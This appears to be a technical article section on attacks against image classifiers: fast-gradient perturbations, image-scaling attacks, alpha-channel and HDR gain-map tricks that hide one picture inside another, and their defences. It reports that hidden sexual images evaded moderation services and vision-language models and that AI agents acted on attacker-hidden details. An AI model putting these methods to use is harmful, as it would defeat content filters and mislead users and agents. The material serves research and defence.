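Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change per pixel was much larger than in the panda photograph, as the formula would suggest, because the digit images have only 784 pixels. People could still read the digits easily, and the pattern of changes did not look like a 3 or a 7.

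GoogLeNet is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that modern networks behave almost linearly over small distances, because designers choose components that are easy to train. For such a network, the gradient of the cost J takes the place of the weights. J measures how badly the model does on the correct label y, and the gradient shows how J responds to each pixel value. The "fast gradient sign method" moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises J:

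$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, so the attacker needs to know them to use this formula directly.

### The two attacks side by side

Let f be the classifier and x a picture that already has the right size for it. An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change for which

$$f(x+\delta) \ne f(x)$$

In an image-scaling attack, the attacker changes a large picture X, and the resizing step g comes before the classifier:

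$$f\big(g(X+\Delta)\big) = f(T), \qquad \text{because } g(X+\Delta)\approx T$$

The attacker uses the properties of f in the first case and those of g in the second.

| | Adversarial perturbation | Image-scaling attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must know | The model's parameters, its answers to many queries, or a similar model | The resizing method and output size |
| Typical change | Faint, to nearly every pixel | Strong, to a small share of pixels |
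| What the model receives | The cat, with faint noise | A picture of a dog |
| Effect on other models | Sometimes works, often less well | Works on any accurate model behind the same resizing step |
| Effect at other input sizes | Usually weaker | The target usually disappears |
| Main defence | Training the model on perturbed pictures | Area scaling, antialiasing or repair filters |

The perturbation is far better hidden than a scaling attack when measured by PSNR, the usual measure of likeness between images. Changing every value by one level gives a PSNR of 48 dB. A nearest-neighbour scaling attack reaches 22 dB at a ratio of 4 if the target and source typically differ by 80 levels. To match the perturbation, the attack would need a ratio of 80, which means a source picture almost 18,000 pixels on each side.

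A scaling attack is much easier to reuse on other models than a perturbation. Perturbations carry over between models to some extent, which Goodfellow and colleagues attribute to the nearly linear behaviour the models share. In one of their tests, perturbed digits caused an error rate of 89.4% on the network they were made for. Digits made for a second network, trained to resist perturbations, caused an error rate of 40.9% on the first. A scaling attack does not become less effective on another model as long as the resized picture is a good copy of the target, because any competent classifier recognises a dog.

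Resizing can also weaken a perturbation. According to *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), all earlier research had assumed that the attacker can feed data directly into the classifier. Many later studies made a similar simplification. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) examined attacks that use one model to alter pictures so that they fool another. Researchers had often given the altered pictures straight to the second model, or had only resized them, instead of applying that model's normal preprocessing. When the team restored each model's own resizing and cropping, the attacks were less successful.

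Safe resizing still offers little protection from an attacker who plans for it. The attacker can take a perturbed 224×224 picture and repeat each pixel in a 3×3 block. Area scaling then averages nine equal values and returns the perturbed picture exactly. Developers have to change the model to defend against perturbations.

### Why a robust model is still fooled

The most common way to change the model is adversarial training, in which developers add perturbed pictures with their correct labels to the training data. In the 2014 experiments on handwritten digits, this lowered a network's error rate on perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same strength left the error rate at 86% to 90%, which fits the linear example, where random changes had almost no effect.

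Progress on harder pictures has been slow. RobustBench ranks models by the share of pictures they still label correctly under a standard set of strong attacks. In April 2026, the top model for CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, correctly labeled 75.22% of unaltered pictures. It correctly labeled only 42.66% when attackers could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. The model dates from 2023, and its developers trained it with 50 million extra synthetic pictures.

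In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) tested a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, whose pictures are larger and more varied. Other researchers had trained this classifier to resist perturbations. Its top-1 accuracy was 57.90% on unaltered pictures, compared with 76.13% for the ordinary version, and fell to 35.09% under an attack that changed each value by about 2 levels on average.

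Even a model with a perfect score on such tests would label the hidden dog a dog. Robustness in this sense means that the answer stays the same for every perturbation up to a chosen size:

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x) \quad \text{whenever } \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

In the CIFAR-100 test, the guarantee that the classifier's answer stays the same covers changes of up to 8 levels per value. A scaling attack changes the picture that reaches the model from the cat to the dog, which typically differ by 80 levels, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. A useful model can't extend the guarantee that far, because a classifier that gave the same answer for every picture within 80 levels of a cat would also have to classify many photographs of dogs as cats.

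Quiring and colleagues likewise wrote in their 2023 study of detection that scaling attacks would work even if neural networks were fully robust to adversarial perturbations, because the resizing step gives the network a perfect picture of the target class.

### Whether the classifier has made a mistake

The label "dog" is correct for the small picture but wrong for the file the user uploaded. Whether the attack produces an adversarial example therefore depends on which of the two counts as the input.

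*Adversarial examples in the physical world* defines an adversarial example as a sample of input data that someone has modified very slightly to make a classifier misclassify it. The altered cat photograph fits this definition if the input is the uploaded file and the classifier is the whole system, including the resizing step. It doesn't fit if the input is the 224×224 grid of numbers that reaches the network, because that grid shows a dog, which is more than a slight change from the cat, and the network classifies it correctly.

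Making the model more accurate doesn't help against a scaling attack because the attack, unlike an adversarial perturbation, relies on the model classifying its input correctly. In Lohn's experiment with antialiasing off, Inception V3 recognised the hidden pictures about as reliably as ordinary ones. A more accurate classifier would presumably have recognised more of them, so the attack would have succeeded more often.

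The resizing code followed its formula, but the method was the wrong choice for the purpose. People shrink a picture to get a smaller picture of the same scene. Someone who steps back from the altered photograph until the pixels blur together still sees a cat, and area scaling gives much the same result. A method that copies one pixel in nine or sixteen produces a different picture.

Lohn compares the problem to SQL injection and cross-site scripting, two old attacks on websites in which the attacker puts commands into text that a program treats as harmless. The standard defense is to clean or restructure the input before using it. Lohn observed in 2020 that this practice was still new in machine learning.

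A content filter that approves a forbidden picture has failed the person who relies on it, whether the scaling step or the model caused the error. The cause is less clear when the scaled-down picture is a rough copy of the target or a blend of two pictures. Models may then disagree about the label, and the model is partly the cause of the error.

### Transparent pictures and HDR photographs

Resizing is only one way for a person and a model to receive different pictures from the same file. Xia and Chen (2025), in *AlphaDog*, exploited transparency. Formats such as PNG can store a fourth value for each pixel, called alpha, which ranges from 0 for fully transparent to 1 for fully opaque. A viewing program uses it to blend the stored picture P with the background B:

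$$\text{visible} = \alpha P + (1-\alpha)B$$

Many classifiers drop alpha and process only P. On a white background (B = 1), the attacker can solve the equation for alpha at every pixel:

$$\alpha = \frac{1-\text{visible}}{1-P}$$

If the stored brightness is 0.4 and a person should see 0.9, alpha is 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. Since alpha can't exceed 1, the visible picture must be at least as bright as the stored one at every pixel, so the attacker has to darken the stored picture or lighten the visible one. Each pixel also has only one alpha value for all three colours, which limits the method to greyscale pictures or grey areas within colour pictures.

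Xia and Chen tested 6,500 such images on 100 image-recognition systems, 80 of them open-source and 20 of them cloud services. Ninety-eight discarded alpha, and the other two replaced it with a plain black or white background. Xia and Chen report that every attack succeeded. In their cat-to-dog example, a person sees a grey cat in Chrome, while an online service labels the file a husky with 100% confidence. Twenty participants noticed nothing unusual about the images. If the attacker designed the image for a white background, traces of the hidden picture may appear in a viewer with a grey one, such as Preview on a Mac.

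Xia and Chen say their attack has the advantage of needing no resizing step, and they describe image-scaling attacks as usually model-dependent. Image-scaling attacks depend on the model only in that each attack image is made for one output size and one family of resizing methods.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) extends the transparency trick to object detection in video. The attack works if the detector discards the alpha channel and the video player keeps it. Like the original trick, it is limited to greyscale.

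A newer method removes the restriction on colour. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the format in which recent phones store high-dynamic-range (HDR) photographs, which have brighter highlights than ordinary ones. Each file contains an ordinary picture and a grid of numbers called the gain map. An ordinary program reads only the picture. On a suitable screen, an HDR viewer multiplies each pixel value by 2 raised to the power of its gain, with a small correction for values near zero. For example, a value of 0.2 with a gain of 2 becomes 0.2 × 2² = 0.8.

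The ordinary and HDR versions usually show the same scene, but an attacker can calculate gains that turn any picture into any other. Using separate gains for red, green and blue makes this work in full colour. Across 400 test files, the ordinary version was exactly as chosen, and the HDR version matched the intended picture with an average PSNR of 43 dB. Ten people compared 20 of the pictures with their originals on HDR devices and noticed no differences.

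Shen and colleagues then hid 100 sexual images behind harmless ones. Six commercial moderation services and nine vision-language models had recognised all 100 when sent them openly, but none recognised any in the altered files. The team also tested five AI agents on tasks such as sending e-mail, where the user saw one set of details and the agent received another. The agents acted on the attacker's version in 95% to 100% of cases. In two other cases, one agent noticed that a file was unusually large, inspected the gain map and found the hidden picture.

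The same study repeated the transparency attack, which got past five of the six moderation services but only one of the nine vision-language models. The software around the other eight presumably blends transparent pixels with a background, as a viewing program does, so the model receives roughly what a person sees.

The gain-map attack also has limits. A website that discards gain maps removes the second picture, and a viewer without HDR shows the harmless one. Shen and colleagues built a detector that compares the two pictures after removing ordinary differences in brightness. It flagged all 600 attack files in their test and one of 134 real phone photographs.

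These attacks work even when the model correctly classifies the picture it receives, so adversarial training would not stop them. Antialiasing wouldn't either, because transparency and gain maps don't depend on pixels that the resizer skips.

### Hiding a perturbation in the sampled pixels

An attacker can exploit the model and the resizing step together, as Gao and colleagues did in 2022. Their attack puts an adversarial perturbation, instead of a picture of a dog, into the pixels that the resizer reads. The model receives a cat with faint noise and gives it the wrong label. Most pixels in the large picture are unchanged or nearly so.

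An attacker may see only the service's final label, having already worked out the resizing settings with the search that Xiao and colleagues described. Existing attacks for this situation, such as HopSkipJump, start from a picture that the service already mislabels and move it towards the original photograph until the label is about to change back. There they add many patterns of random noise, record which ones keep the wrong label, and use the results to estimate which direction to move next. Repeating these steps, with thousands of queries in total, gives a mislabelled picture very close to the original.

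Applied directly to a large picture, this method wastes most of its effort. At a ratio of 3, OpenCV's bilinear method ignores eight pixels in nine, so most of the random noise has no effect on the answer. Gao and colleagues therefore draw the noise at the small size, as a pattern u, and then work out where it belongs in the large picture. An exact solution would mean solving the scaling attack's optimisation problem for every pattern, which would take too long. They use the gradient of its error instead:

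$$U = \nabla_U \big\lVert g(X+U) - \big(g(X)+u\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

When g is an ordinary resizing method, this gradient, taken at U = 0, spreads each value of u over the source pixels in proportion to their weights. The smallest source change that produces a given change in a single output pixel has the same proportions. The sign doesn't matter because the noise is random. In a comparison on 50 pictures, the shortcut made the attack only slightly less successful. At one limit on the size of the change, the attack succeeded 60.0% of the time with the shortcut and 63.7% with the exact calculation.

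The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 672×672 pixels, a ResNet-50 classifier that takes 224×224 inputs, and OpenCV's bilinear scaling. The team measured the change to each photograph as the square root of the sum of squared changes, divided by the scaling ratio, so that equal values mean equal PSNR at every picture size. Their limit of 1.0 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about two thirds of a level. They counted any wrong label as a success.

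With 10,000 queries per picture, HopSkipJump stayed within this limit for 33% of the pictures when it attacked the model alone. The combined attack did so for 74%. Attacking the whole system without the researchers' special noise succeeded for only 36%, so nearly all of the gain came from placing the noise in the right pixels. A second existing attack, Sign-OPT, improved from 30.5% to 66.3%.

The cost formula for the ordinary scaling attack also accounts for the size of the gain. Suppose a perturbation of size ‖δ‖ is enough to change the label at the small size. If the kernels don't overlap, the smallest change to the large picture that has the same effect is ‖δ‖/‖w‖, where w is the list of weights for one output pixel. Dividing by β gives

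$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\beta\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

OpenCV's bilinear method copies single pixels at ratios of 3 and 5, so ‖w‖ is 1 and the change should shrink threefold and fivefold. A test on photographs of faces, in which the classifier had to tell whether the mouth was slightly open, came very close to this. The table shows the results after 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Median size of the change | Success within a limit of 2.0 |
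|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 224×224 | 5.26 | 10.8% |
| Whole system, 672×672 (ratio 3) | 1.73 | 59.6% |
| Whole system, 1120×1120 (ratio 5) | 1.03 | 90.4% |

The formula predicts 1.75 and 1.05. For area scaling, β‖w‖ equals 1, so the large picture should give the attacker no advantage. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in a separate test where the attacker had full access to the model. Neither OpenCV's area scaling nor Pillow's bilinear method made the attack more effective than an attack on the model alone.

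A simpler way to combine the two techniques is to perturb the small picture first and then hide the result in the large one with a standard scaling attack. This did worse after 20,000 queries than the joint attack did after 5,000. Perturbed pictures found through queries lie very close to the point where the label changes, so a slightly inexact copy may get the correct label again. A hidden picture of a dog is far from that point, so small errors are much less likely to change its label.

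The team also tested the attack on Tencent's commercial image-recognition service. They used 100 ImageNet photographs and made 3,000 queries for each, at a cost of $1.18 per photograph. An attack succeeded if it lowered the service's score for the correct label from above 50% to below 10%. Within a limit of 2.0, the standard attack succeeded for 21.8% of the photographs and the combined attack for 51.7%. The service's resizing therefore still gave attackers an advantage some time after Tencent had confirmed the original problem and begun working on a fix.

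### Why four of five defences left an advantage

Gao and colleagues tested the combined attack against five defences that work well against ordinary scaling attacks: the median filter, the random filter, and the three detectors from *Decamouflage*. Only the random filter removed the attacker's advantage.

The median filter is a strong defence when the attacker wants to hide a picture of a dog, because the value planted in each sampled pixel is usually far from its neighbours' values, and the attacker has to change about half of those neighbours. When the attacker hides a perturbation instead, the planted value may be only two levels brighter than the median. If 55 of the 95 neighbours in a window are darker than the planted value, then by the filter's formula the attacker needs to change only eight of them, by a level or two each.

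The filter did cause another problem for the attack. HopSkipJump searches by moving pixel values further and further in one direction, but the median often doesn't change in response. In a window with the values 1, 2 and 3, raising the middle value lifts the median to 3 at most, and raising it further only damages the picture. Gao and colleagues solved this by calculating directions with a weighted average instead of the median. The average leaves out the most extreme values.

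The table shows how often HopSkipJump succeeded on ImageNet within the limit of 1.0:

| Queries per picture | Model alone | Vulnerable resizing | Median filter, attack adapted | Median filter, attack not adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.0% | 74.0% | 39.2% | 19.0% |
| 15,000 | 45.0% | 88.0% | 57.7% | 30.0% |
| 20,000 | 53.0% | 90.0% | 67.0% | 34.0% |

With the median filter in place, the adapted attack was only about six percentage points ahead of the attack on the model alone at 10,000 queries, compared with 41 points without the filter. When the attacker didn't adapt, the filter made the system harder to attack than the model alone. Gao and colleagues call most scaling defences in this setting "ineffective", which is therefore too strong for the median filter, although the adapted attack keeps a lead that grows with the number of queries.

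The detectors failed because the perturbation was too weak. In the shrink-and-enlarge test from *Decamouflage*, the threshold corresponds to a difference of about 41 levels between a picture and its copy. For an ordinary photograph, this difference comes mainly from lost detail, and a perturbation of less than one level barely adds to it. Scores for attacked and clean pictures overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. The darkest-value filter gave similar results. The third detector counts bright points in the Fourier spectrum, and the perturbation was too weak to produce any.

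The random filter replaces each suspect pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour. An attacker can't know which one, and so has to plan for the average result. Gao and colleagues calculated this average for a 3×3 window. Each of the nine pixels has a one-in-nine chance of being copied to any position that the kernel reads. If k_ij is the weight of a position, the expected weight of a source pixel is

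$$\sum_{i,j} \tfrac{1}{9}\,k_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{9}$$

because the kernel's weights add up to 1. On average, the filter followed by any resizing method therefore behaves like area scaling, and no pixel has enough weight to be worth targeting. In the version that Quiring and colleagues designed, the filter never copies a pixel that the resizer would read, so the attacker's favourite pixels have no weight at all. An attack with full access to the model gained no advantage from the resizing step either.

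The random filter doesn't defend against adversarial perturbations, because an attacker can still perturb the picture without exploiting the resizing step. The filter also changes some of the classifier's answers on clean pictures. Gao and colleagues recommend resizing methods that are safe by design instead of additional filters, which is consistent with the evidence for area scaling.

### A different threat

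Quiring and colleagues left the combined attack out of their 2023 comparison of detectors. They argued that it belongs to a different threat scenario because it depends on the model and requires repeated adjustments, as an adversarial attack does. The attacks they studied only make the resizer produce the target image, regardless of the model.

With a scaling attack alone, an attacker who wants to hide a dog in a picture of a cat needs at most a few hundred queries to find a service's settings, and can then compute any number of attack images offline. An attack that combines scaling with perturbation needs thousands of queries for each picture, and in these experiments it produced a wrong label but not one the attacker had chosen. Limiting queries or watching for long series of nearly identical uploads would hinder the combined attack much more.

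But the objection doesn't settle which defence to choose. Gao and colleagues showed that the median filter doesn't fully close the weakness in the resizing step, although a company that installs it to stop hidden pictures may reasonably expect it to. The 2023 study also didn't test whether its newer detectors, which check the exact positions where peaks should appear in the spectrum, can find a perturbation this faint.

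Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter!*, found that a single step before a classifier, such as resizing or compression, can make query-based attacks up to seven times less effective. Such a step often gives the same result for many different inputs, so an attack that ignores it wastes queries on changes that have no effect. This protection depends on the attacker not knowing about the step. Sitawarin and colleagues also designed attacks that account for known steps, which outperformed attacks that don't, and a method for finding out which steps a service uses.

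Carnegie Mellon University's 2026 experiments on GPT-4o fit this pattern, since knowing the model's hidden input size made ordinary perturbations more effective. Those perturbations did not use skipped pixels, so switching to area scaling would not necessarily remove the advantage.
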